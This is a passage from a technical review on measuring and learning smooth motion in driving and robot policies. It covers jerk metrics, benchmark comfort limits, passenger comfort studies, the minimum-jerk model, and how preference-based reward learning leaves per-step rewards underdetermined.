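| Hesitation | The car starts to change lanes, drifts back and starts again | The gripper stops short of the cup, creeps forward and stops again |

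An abrupt change may last a single step. In the simulator that Rothenhäusler and colleagues studied, the standard controls let a policy go from full braking to full throttle in 0.1 seconds. Oscillation continues for as long as the policy runs, and each swing may be small. Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* that oscillation can damage real robots' *actuators*, the motors that carry out the commands.

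A jump between plans can occur even when each plan is smooth on its own. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen-Drive, a driving system that makes a new plan every half second. After reinforcement learning, 83% of its plans in one test predicted that the car was about to slow down. But the next plan typically raised the speed again, on average to 2.2 m/s above what the previous plan had predicted for the same moment.

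Hesitation can involve very little jerk, since a car can creep forward and stop gently, repeatedly. A measure of progress or commitment is more likely to detect hesitation. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) describes a lane-keeping score that discourages "half-commit" lane changes, in which the car lingers between two lanes.

### Measures that disagree

*Peak jerk* is the largest jerk in a drive, ignoring its sign, and *mean jerk* is the average size over all the steps. Both describe the motion. Reinforcement learning researchers often measure the commands instead, for example with the mean change in action per step:

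$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert$$

Christmann and colleagues use a frequency-weighted score. A Fourier transform first splits the sequence of commands into waves of different frequencies, and the score is then

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

where $M_i$ is the size of the wave at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Higher scores mean rougher control, and a wobble at 5 Hz (five cycles a second) adds five times as much as a wobble of the same size at 1 Hz. What counts as a good score differs from task to task, so it is mainly useful for comparing policies on the same task.

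These measures can rank the same two drives in opposite orders. Take two sequences of eight acceleration commands, in m/s², issued ten times a second:

- Step: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2
- Chatter: 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2

| Measure | Step | Chatter | Rougher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one step | 2.0 | 0.4 | Step |
| Mean change per step | 0.29 | 0.40 | Chatter |
| Frequency-weighted score | 0.18 | 0.05 | Step |

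If the car followed the commands exactly, the peak jerk would be 20 m/s³ for the step and 4 m/s³ for the chatter. The mean is higher for the chatter because the step sequence changes only once, and the step's mean falls further the longer the car then holds its command. The frequency-weighted score rates the step as worse, although it might seem designed to catch chatter, because a sudden step contains waves of many frequencies and this one is large. The score is also the same for a slow weave of size 1 at 1 Hz and a fast buzz of size 0.2 at 5 Hz.

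Measures of smoothness can also conflict for trained policies. When Zhu and colleagues compared the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning, its planned headings wavered less afterwards, but the car's peak jerk rose slightly. Comparing whole distributions avoids relying on a single number. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this for cars approaching traffic lights. Its policies, trained on a reward that included comfort, produced less jerk than human drivers, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably lead to high jerk.

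### Comfort limits in driving benchmarks

The most widely reused limits come from nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software. According to the nuplan-devkit documentation, nuPlan's developers set them by examining a dataset of expert drives. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that scores four-second plans, applies the same limits, and its second version adds a test for jumps between plans. The test limits the root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large gaps, between two successive plans over the period they share. *CodeWAM* (2026) lists the test's four limits.

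| Quantity | Limit within a drive | Limit on the difference between successive plans |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | |
| Total acceleration | | 0.7 m/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ | |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | 0.5 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | 0.1 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | 0.1 rad/s² |

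The limits within a drive are pass or fail, so a drive with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³ gets the same comfort score as one with almost none. They are also easy to meet. Zhu and colleagues found that only 410 of 291,504 NAVSIM evaluations (0.14%) failed the comfort test. One of the six checks could never fail, because the simulator always recorded sideways acceleration as zero.

The comparison between plans is much stricter. One planner, ReCogDrive-8B, passed it 77% of the time before reinforcement learning and 20% afterward. Another planner, NoRD, improved from 60% to 65%, so the training method alone does not determine the result.

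*Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³, less than a quarter of nuPlan's.

### What passengers feel

The evidence that low jerk makes a ride comfortable is mixed. *Unified Semantic Reasoning and Planning for Autonomous Driving* asserts that comfort depends more on jerk than on acceleration. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) tested this on people in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* and found nearly the opposite.

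In one study, 23 people sat in a moving simulator with their eyes closed, felt 136 brief pushes each, and said how uncomfortable each push was. Their answers were converted to a seven-step scale from "Excellent" to "Terrible". In a model of the pooled data, an extra 1 m/s² of peak acceleration made a forward push about 2.3 steps worse, while an extra 10 m/s³ of jerk made it about half a step better. Higher jerk was associated with less discomfort for 12 people and more discomfort for six, and had no clear effect on the other five.

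The experiment's design probably explains much of this result. For a given peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk is also shorter. Some participants said the briefest pushes ended too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues accept that high jerk may still add to discomfort. They also tested isolated pushes, so we can learn little from the results about a steering wheel that wobbles for six seconds.

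Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, review earlier studies that consistently favour lower jerk, including one in which jerk mattered more than acceleration. But their own experiment gave a more mixed result. On a test track, 36 passengers experienced several ways of braking, two of which reached the same deceleration of 1 m/s². One built up steadily, with an initial jerk of 0.6 m/s³. The other imitated a professional chauffeur, with an initial jerk of 1 m/s³, a two-second pause at half strength, and then a gentler increase. More passengers chose the chauffeur's version as their favourite, and they described it as calmer, although its peak jerk was higher. For stop signs, they seemed to prefer the steady version. Passengers' preferences apparently depend on the pattern of braking as well as its peak jerk.

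Both studies also suggest that the nuPlan limits are a poor guide to comfort. De Winkel and colleagues' participants typically rated forward accelerations above 2.12 m/s² as "Terrible" and were slightly less tolerant of backward ones, while the nuPlan limit for braking is 4.05 m/s². Horn and colleagues cite 0.53 m/s³ as the smallest jerk people notice on average, about an eighth of the nuPlan limit. A drive that meets the nuPlan limits is within the range of expert driving, but a passenger might still dislike it.

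*Toward better drivability* fits a Bradley-Terry model to drivers' preferences among acceleration profiles for electric cars. It then compares the fitted scores with features of each profile, including peak jerk and the time taken to reach it.

### The minimum-jerk model of reaching

The classic benchmark for smooth human motion comes from neuroscience. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The Coordination of Arm Movements*, proposed that when a person moves a hand from one point to another, the hand follows the path with the least total squared jerk:

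$$\min \int_0^T \left( \dddot{x}^{\,2} + \dddot{y}^{\,2} \right) dt$$

If the hand starts and ends at rest, the solution is a straight line along which the distance covered is

$$x(t) = D\left(10\,s^3 - 15\,s^4 + 6\,s^5\right), \qquad s = t/T$$

for a movement of length $D$ and duration $T$. The speed follows a symmetrical bell curve and peaks halfway at 1.875 times the average. This matched the roughly straight paths and bell-shaped speeds that Flash and Hogan recorded.

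The same minimum-jerk curve gives a standard for the lane change. A car following it to move 3.5 metres sideways in six seconds would reach a peak sideways acceleration of 0.56 m/s² and a peak jerk of 0.97 m/s³. A hand following it to move 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds has a peak jerk of 83 m/s³, about 20 times nuPlan's limit for a car. Peak jerk depends heavily on the distance and the time allowed, so a limit chosen for cars can't be used for arms.

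The model describes the movement well, but that does not prove that the brain minimises jerk. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) inferred which cost functions would explain 15 people's pointing movements. Among seven candidates, joint acceleration dominated, and smooth changes in torque contributed less. Jerk was not a candidate, so this does not refute Flash and Hogan, but it shows that other cost functions can also produce reaches with bell-shaped speed profiles.

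### Where smoothness and good driving separate

When a child runs into the road, a car should brake fully, even though going from gentle acceleration to full braking exceeds every jerk limit above. In Rothenhäusler and colleagues' simulations, 0.48% of cars collided when the policy could command any acceleration, 1.65% when it was held to the limits of aggressive human driving, and 2.27% under ordinary comfort limits. The lowest figure somewhat overstates the benefit of removing the limits, because the unrestricted policy exceeded even the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of its steps, often with last-second swerves that hardly any human driver would attempt.

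A car can drift smoothly into the wrong lane without lowering its comfort score. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of drives with the same speeds, in which one car followed its route and the other travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. Both cars in each pair got the same comfort score. A lane-keeping check can also penalise a smooth lane change. NAVSIM's check fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds, outside intersections. The minimum-jerk lane change above spends about 2.6 seconds that far from both lane centres, so it can fail the check.

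A vehicle's mass can hide chatter in its commands. If a car receives +1 and −1 m/s² on alternate steps, its speed changes by at most 0.1 m/s each way, and a heavy car with a slow throttle will barely respond. NAVSIM can hide chatter in a similar way, because a simulated controller follows each plan and the benchmark scores the resulting motion. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive's plans called for peak braking of 1.88 m/s² on average, but the simulated car reached only 0.53 m/s². Zhu and colleagues smoothed away at least 70% of the wavering in another planner's planned headings, and its average score changed by less than 0.01. The passenger may not notice such chatter, but the steering motor still has to respond to it.

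## What a ranking leaves undetermined at each moment

Many different sets of per-step rewards fit the same ranking equally well, and they can reward quite different driving.

### Two rewards with the same loss

Suppose two reward models score the same four-step drive as follows.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Uneven | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

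If both models give the worse drive a return of 2, the better drive leads by 2 under each. The Bradley-Terry probability is then $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$ and the loss is 0.127 for both models. The gradient is also the same, so training on this comparison doesn't favor either model. In general, changes to the step rewards that add up to zero over each compared drive don't change the loss. If a network could score each step of a 60-step lane change separately, there would be 59 independent ways to make such changes.

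The choice matters once a policy trains on the rewards. Under the uneven model, a policy that can return to states like those in steps 1 and 3, and stay there, earns 3 per step instead of 1.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance. They fitted a scoring network to comparisons of 64-step segments from ten simulated manipulation tasks. The network scored each action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the usual action in that state, but these scores add up over a segment just as rewards do. Policies trained on single-step scores succeeded 67% of the time with an ordinary network and 63% with a Transformer, a kind of network that reads whole sequences. When policies were instead trained to copy the recorded actions, with each action weighted according to its segment's total score, success rose to 78% with both networks. In a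 separate test, the single-step version got much worse as the training segments grew from one step to about 16, though the amount of data stayed roughly the same.

Segment weights suited the data Taranovic and colleagues used, because each segment came from a single policy and its quality was fairly constant. They acknowledge that the method works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. If a well-timed merge includes a wobble, for example, the wobble would get the same weight as the rest of the merge.

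### How far more comparisons help

A real network can't assign a separate reward to each moment, because similar states get similar rewards. If the states from step 2 appear in many other drives, comparing those drives may rule out the −1. Cutting drives into segments can also help, depending on the segment length. Every two-step segment of the drive above totals 2 under both models. A three-step segment totals 3 under the even model and either 5 or 1 under the uneven one, so only comparisons of the three-step segments can distinguish the models.

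T-REX's robot experiments used 50-step segments, over which the ups and downs of a reward that alternates like this cancel exactly. In most of the Atari games, the segments were 50 to 100 observations long. Over 51 steps, the uneven model gives a total of 53 or 49 instead of 51, a discrepancy that would be easy to miss among the other differences between two segments. Comparing segments of equal length also doesn't determine the overall level of the reward, since adding the same constant to every step never changes a comparison. If the constant is positive, a policy can gain reward by making the drive last longer.

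T-REX's segments also inherit their labels from whole trajectories, and those labels can be wrong. Suppose the true step rewards of the better drive are 3, 3, −1 and −1, because the driver merges well and then wobbles, while the worse drive earns 0, 0, 1 and 1. Cutting both drives in half gives four pairs of segments, and the inherited label is wrong for the two pairs that include the wobble. Drawing more segments from these drives would repeat the mistake.

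Inherited labels do narrow the choice between the even and uneven models. Under these labels, every short piece of the better drive must score higher than every short piece of the worse one, and the easiest way to fit that is to spread the reward evenly. But this preference for the even model comes from the labelling rule, not from the judge.

Having people judge the short segments themselves, as Christiano and colleagues did, is safer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing whole trajectories can make it hard to work out which steps deserve the credit, and that shorter segments ease this. But nobody can judge a single step, which is a tenth of a second of driving, and even a one-second clip contains ten steps.

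### What the inputs rule out

More comparisons cannot help if the reward model lacks the information it needs. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, ran into this in a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of drives, and a network learned part of each person's reward from the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from another car. For one participant, the network gave the same value to being ahead of the other car as to being behind it, since the distance is the same. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, it turned out that this person preferred to be ahead. (The extra input did not have the same effect for everyone.)

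A change of command can be invisible in the same way. For example, suppose a car is on an empty, straight road, and the reward model receives its speed and the current command, which is an acceleration of +1 or −1 m/s² held for 0.1 seconds. Here are two drives that start at 20.0 m/s.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A, speed | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
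| Drive A, command | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Drive B, speed | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Drive B, command | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Both drives contain the same four combinations of speed and command, twice each. Whatever the reward function $r(s,a)$ is, the return of either drive is therefore

$$2r(20.0,+1) + 2r(20.1,-1) + 2r(20.0,-1) + 2r(19.9,+1)$$

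But the command reverses four times in drive A and six times in drive B. Even if a thousand people all preferred drive A, the model would still predict a 50% chance of that preference, and a bigger network would not change this. A reward based on speed alone fails for the same reason. (With a discount the two returns could differ, but only because of when each combination occurs.)

If the previous command is also an input, the reward can deduct a quarter of the squared change in command. Each reversal changes the command by 2, so it lowers the reward by 1. Drive A then gets −4 and drive B gets −6, and the predicted chance that a person prefers drive A rises to 0.881.

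In this example, the extra input could be either the previous command or a measurement of the car's current acceleration, which shows what that command was. Penalizing signs of rough motion such as a high yaw rate, as suggested earlier for D-REX, is less direct and also discourages smooth turns with the same yaw rate.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) also object that the standard model scores each step independently and adds up the scores. They train the reward network to predict the next state as well, so that its internal features reflect what an action leads to. On a simulated walking task with 50 comparisons, this raised performance from 21% to 66% of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved. But their reward still depends only on the current state and action, so it would give drives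 A and B the same return.

### T-REX's control penalty

T-REX's reward network takes only states as input. For the robots, Brown and colleagues added a control penalty, $-c\lVert a_t \rVert^2$, where $a_t$ lists the joint torques and $c$ is a small constant. This penalty was the only part of the reward that depended directly on the commands. They describe it as a common safety assumption in robotics, and they checked that a policy trained on the penalty alone does not move forward.

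The penalty charges for effort and not for changes in effort. For a single joint over four steps, it works out like this:

| Torques | Penalty | Total change in torque |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $4c$ | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | $4c$ | 6 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | $c$ | 3 |

Steady torque at full strength gets the same penalty as full-strength chatter and four times the penalty of half-strength chatter. The penalty still helps a little, because a policy that uses small torques can't swing between large ones. The states of these robots include joint velocities, so the learned part of the reward could also have come to disfavour shaking limbs if trajectories with shaking had tended to rank low. The combined reward had no term that directly penalized changes in torque. The experiments measured distance travelled, so they don't show how smoothly the trained robots moved.

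### Credit for the wrong feature

Even with the right inputs, a reward network can assign reward to a feature that only tends to accompany good trajectories. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, a robot that feeds a person, and a robot that scratches an itch. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, fitted a reward network to them, and trained policies on both the true and the learned reward.

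| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In *reward misidentification*, the learned reward predicts preferences well, but a policy trained on it behaves badly. In the reaching task, the fault lay with the learned reward rather than policy training, because the reward gave the failed policy a return of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4.

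The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. Higher joint speeds had correlated weakly with higher reward in the training data, and spinning extended that correlation to speeds far beyond any in the data. In the feeding task, nearly every demonstration approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction instead of getting it close to the mouth. It gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the person's head than to one at the mouth. Similarly, if the higher-ranked drivers happened to make more small steering corrections, a network could learn to reward the corrections.

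Removing irrelevant inputs, including joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, but a reward model without joint speeds is also less likely to detect a shaking arm. Leaving out a relevant input can be much worse. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the spoon reached the mouth after spilling its contents. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model may need an input that the policy can do without.

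In the scratching task, a scratch counted only if the point of contact had moved far enough since the last contact. The reward model received the information it needed from the previous time step but still failed to learn this rule, even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved dramatically once the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had happened. By analogy, a reward model that receives the previous action may work better if the change in command is a separate input, so that it doesn't have to learn to subtract one command from another.

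### Acrobatic drones

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used preference learning to train a policy to fly a real 220-gram drone in continuous vertical loops, a task where smoothness is part of the goal. The policy sets the total thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second. One person watched pairs of simulated flight clips, each lasting 1.25 seconds, or about 62 commands, and chose the better clip in each pair. The annotator could answer "I can't tell" and get a new pair, so collecting 1,000 usable labels took 1,064 comparisons. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

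The reward model was an ensemble of five networks. At each step, the method takes the mean and standard deviation of their five outputs and treats the reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with those values. If the draws at different steps are independent, the return is normally distributed too, and the probability that flight 1 beats flight 2 is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

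Here $\mu$ is the sum of the mean rewards, $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the squared standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more the networks' predictions differ, the closer the probability gets to 0.5.

This formula treats the ambiguity about how reward is divided between moments as uncertainty. Suppose the ensemble contains only the even and uneven models from the start of this section. Both give the drive a return of 4, but their rewards differ by 2 at every step, a standard deviation of 1. Over four steps, $\sigma$ is therefore 2. If their rewards don't differ at any step of the rival drive, which has a return of 2, the predicted probability is $\Phi(1) = 0.84$. It would be practically 1 if their rewards didn't differ on the first drive either. Training can raise the probability by making the networks divide the reward between steps in the same way, but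 that division could be wrong.

The method also adds a loss term that keeps the disagreement from vanishing, and it reinitializes the worst network before each round of retraining. To encourage exploration, it gives the policy a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree.

Merk and colleagues first tested the method with 1,000 labels that they generated from a hand-written reward. Measured by that same reward, its policies averaged 382 over three runs, compared with 239 for a standard preference method and 432 for policies trained on the hand-written reward itself. The standard deviations were 81, 158 and 191, so the gaps are quite uncertain. With the human labels there was no true score, and the annotator picked the final policy by eye. That policy flew the loops on the real drone without further training. A second policy learned a vertical figure of eight from human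 preferences alone and flew that too.

The annotator called 76 of the 1,000 pairs a tie. On the other 924, the hand-written reward agreed with the annotator's choice 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Merk and colleagues conclude that a hand-written reward misses things that people judge as a whole, such as smoothness and timing. The annotator had also designed the hand-written reward, so the disagreement can't come from unfamiliarity with the task. But there was only one annotator, and inconsistent answers would also produce low agreement. Separating the two explanations would require repeated pairs or more annotators.

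Merk and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that annotators can see the shape and smoothness of a flight path but can't directly perceive thrust commands, angular velocities or energy use, and that their judgment also depends on the camera angle. The reward networks in this study received the previous action, so they could have learned to penalize changes in command. However, the labels held evidence about such changes only when the changes visibly affected the flight. The hand-written reward contained a small penalty on high-frequency commands, which would be hard to judge from a video. The human-trained policy had no such penalty. It flew successfully, but the study did not measure how smooth its commands were.

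### Reward models that read the sequence

Instead of adding inputs by hand, a reward model can read the whole history. *Preference Transformer* (2023) does this with a Transformer that produces a reward and an importance weight for each step. As *PEARL* (2023) writes it out, the return in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$\hat G(\tau) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

The reward at step $t$ depends on everything up to that step, so it is no longer Markovian, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment.

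This deals with the previous-action problem because the history at each step includes the previous command, so the model can give drives A and B different returns. One previous command is enough to detect chatter, but a longer history helps detect a driver's hesitation, which may last several seconds. The weights also allow one hard brake to count for more than fifty uneventful steps. The policy then needs some of the same history as input to determine which command would be a small change.

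Reading the sequence doesn't settle how to divide the reward between moments, because the comparison still constrains only the weighted sum. The weights also add another way to get the same sum, since a weight of 0.5 and a reward of 2 contribute as much as a weight of 0.25 and a reward of 4. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that most Bradley-Terry methods ignore the problem of dividing reward between moments, and it also uses a weighted sum of step rewards.

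The practical gains look modest so far. In Taranovic and colleagues' manipulation tests with 500 comparisons, Preference Transformer succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 70.7% for a standard method that scores steps individually. It scored lower than that method on each of four simulated walking and running robots. These tests measured task performance, so the results might not show a benefit for smoothness.

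### Asking people for their reasons

A ranking also doesn't show why one drive was better, so some recent methods also collect people's reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on simulated scenes with two cubes, where the larger cube was always the right choice. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. With camera images as input, a standard model trained on two tasks ranked only 17% of the picking comparisons correctly after the swap, so it had mostly learned the colour.

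Their method adds a sentence to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model turns the sentence into a direction in the reward network's feature space. Training then pushes the network to predict the preference from the part of each trajectory's features that lies along this direction, and not from the rest. Accuracy on the same test rose to 71%, and to 96% with four tasks. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons produced 78% accuracy, compared with 54% for a standard single-task model. Software wrote all the reasons, and people's reasons would be messier. "It was smoother" is an obvious reason to give for preferring a drive, but this network encodes each state and action separately and then combines the results, so it would also fail to distinguish drives A and B.

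Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". Their data were 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. The network predicts the tags from the average of its features over the clip, as well as predicting which clip the person preferred. Nayak and colleagues also state that comparisons do not uniquely identify the per-step reward, and they add a penalty to choose between the candidates:

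$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t^2 + \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (r_{t+1} - r_t)^2$$

The penalty is $1 + 0 = 1$ for the even model and $5 + 16 = 21$ for the uneven one, so a very small weight on this term breaks the tie.

They then trained policies on the robot's ordinary task reward plus 0.2 times the learned reward. Three people compared the results without knowing which policy was which.

| Reward model trained with | Success | Preferred by annotators |
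|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped considerably on their own, but the penalty did at least as well without anyone having to give reasons. With the learned reward at half that weight, the full combination had the highest success rate, 78.3% compared with 75.0% for the penalty without reasons, and the annotators rated the two about equally.

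A reason such as a "smoothness" tag applies to the whole clip, so it can show that smoothness mattered but not which moment was rough. The penalty spreads the reward over time, which rules out arbitrary spikes but can also blur the low reward for a moment that really was bad, such as one hard brake. It also acts on the reward and not on the robot's commands, so if the reward stays constant throughout a drive, the penalty is zero even if the steering reverses at every step.

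## The assumption that people act almost optimally at every step

A recorded steering command is evidence of what a driver wants only if those wants affect the command. Methods that learn from demonstrations usually assume *per-timestep optimality*, meaning that the person's action at each moment was the best one in that state, or nearly so. Nobody steers optimally ten times a second. The assumption can contribute to jerky driving in a learned policy, though less than one might expect, and it doesn't explain the jerkiness of policies learned from rankings.

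### Five assumptions side by side

In the formulas, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $V^*(s)$ is the value of $Q^*$ for the best action in that state. If merging now is worth 10 and waiting one more step is worth 9, then $V^*$ is 10 and waiting is worth 1 less.

| Name | What it assumes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | The person always takes the best action | $a_t = \arg\max_a Q^*(s_t,a)$ |
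| Boltzmann-rational action | The person takes better actions more often | $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ |
| Maximum entropy | The person follows better trajectories more often | $p(\tau) \propto e^{\beta G(\tau)}$ |
| Return comparison | A judge tends to prefer the higher return | $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)\big)$ |
| Regret comparison | A judge tends to prefer the lower regret | $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{Reg}(\tau_2) - \mathrm{Reg}(\tau_1)\big)$ |

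Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and *regret* is a trajectory's total shortfall from optimal action:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If merging is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, a Boltzmann-rational driver merges 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the driver becomes optimal. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call the Boltzmann-rational model one of the most common in inverse reinforcement learning.

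Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the same rule to whole trajectories. It is named for the distribution it uses, which is the most random of all distributions over trajectories with a given average return. Although the rule is defined over whole trajectories, it also determines how people are assumed to act at every step, so it is a stronger assumption than it seems.

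### How a choice of trajectory becomes a choice at each step

Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic, so each action leads to one known next state, and that there is no discount. Let $Z(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\beta G}$ over every possible way of continuing from state $s$. (If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the number remaining counts as part of the state.)

A driver has reached state $s_t$ and collected a return of $G_{\text{past}}$ on the way. The probability that the driver now takes action $a$, which leads to state $s'$, is the total weight of all trajectories with this past and this action, divided by the total weight of all trajectories with this past:

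$$p(a \mid \text{past}, s_t) = \frac{e^{\beta G_{\text{past}}}\, e^{\beta r(s_t,a)}\, Z(s')}{e^{\beta G_{\text{past}}}\, Z(s_t)} = \frac{e^{\beta r(s_t,a)}\, Z(s')}{Z(s_t)}$$

The past cancels. Writing $\tilde V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$ and $\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \tilde V(s')$ turns this into

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta(\tilde Q(s,a) - \tilde V(s))}$$

which is a Boltzmann choice at each step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the link in the other direction: with deterministic dynamics, a policy of this form produces trajectories in proportion to their exponentiated return.

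The match with the Boltzmann-rational action in the table is approximate, because $\tilde Q$ is a "soft" value that also depends on how many good continuations an action leaves open. Suppose there is one way to stay behind a lorry and three ways to overtake it, all with the same return. Then $Q^*$ is the same for staying and overtaking, so a Boltzmann-rational driver using $Q^*$ stays half the time, while the maximum entropy driver stays a quarter of the time.

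Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that, under this assumption, each action is independent of all earlier actions given the current state, so past behaviour can't improve a prediction of future behaviour. For example, a driver who has held the wheel slightly too far left for the last second would be no more likely to do so at the next step than any other driver in the same position.

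Random dynamics complicate the formula. Suppose a driver can wait, for a guaranteed return of 1, or pull out and hope that the car behind makes room, for a return of 4 if it does and −4 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Pulling out has an average return of 0, but if we weight each outcome by its chance and its exponentiated return, with $\beta = 1$, the driver pulls out 91% of the time because the lucky outcome dominates the sum. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that the agent assumes it can influence the dynamics to a limited extent.

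Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, removes this optimism. Its key idea, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), is that an action can't depend on states that haven't happened yet. The driver then compares average returns of 1 and 0 and pulls out 27% of the time. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when the dynamics are deterministic. In the causal version, each action also depends only on the current state, so the errors stay independent.

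### What independent errors do to a steering wheel

Suppose that the value of a steering angle falls with the square of its distance from the best angle $a^*$, so that $Q^*(s,a)$ equals a constant minus $k(a - a^*)^2$. The Boltzmann model then draws the driver's angle from a normal distribution centred on $a^*$ with variance $1/(2\beta k)$. If $\beta k$ is 1,250, the standard deviation is 0.02 radians, or a little over one degree at the steering wheel. The driver makes a new small error of this kind every 0.1 seconds.

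If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and successive errors have correlation $\rho$, the typical (root-mean-square) steering rate that they cause is

$$\frac{\sigma_e\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\Delta t}$$

With independent errors, this is $0.02 \times \sqrt{2}/0.1$, or 0.28 radians per second. With a correlation of 0.95, which means an error takes about 1.4 seconds to halve, it falls to 0.06 radians per second. The table also gives the sideways jerk for a car travelling at 30 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and front wheels that turn one degree for every 15 degrees the steering wheel turns.

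| Correlation between successive errors | Steering rate | Sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 rad/s | 6.3 m/s³ |
| 0.5 | 0.20 rad/s | 4.4 m/s³ |
| 0.95 | 0.06 rad/s | 1.4 m/s³ |

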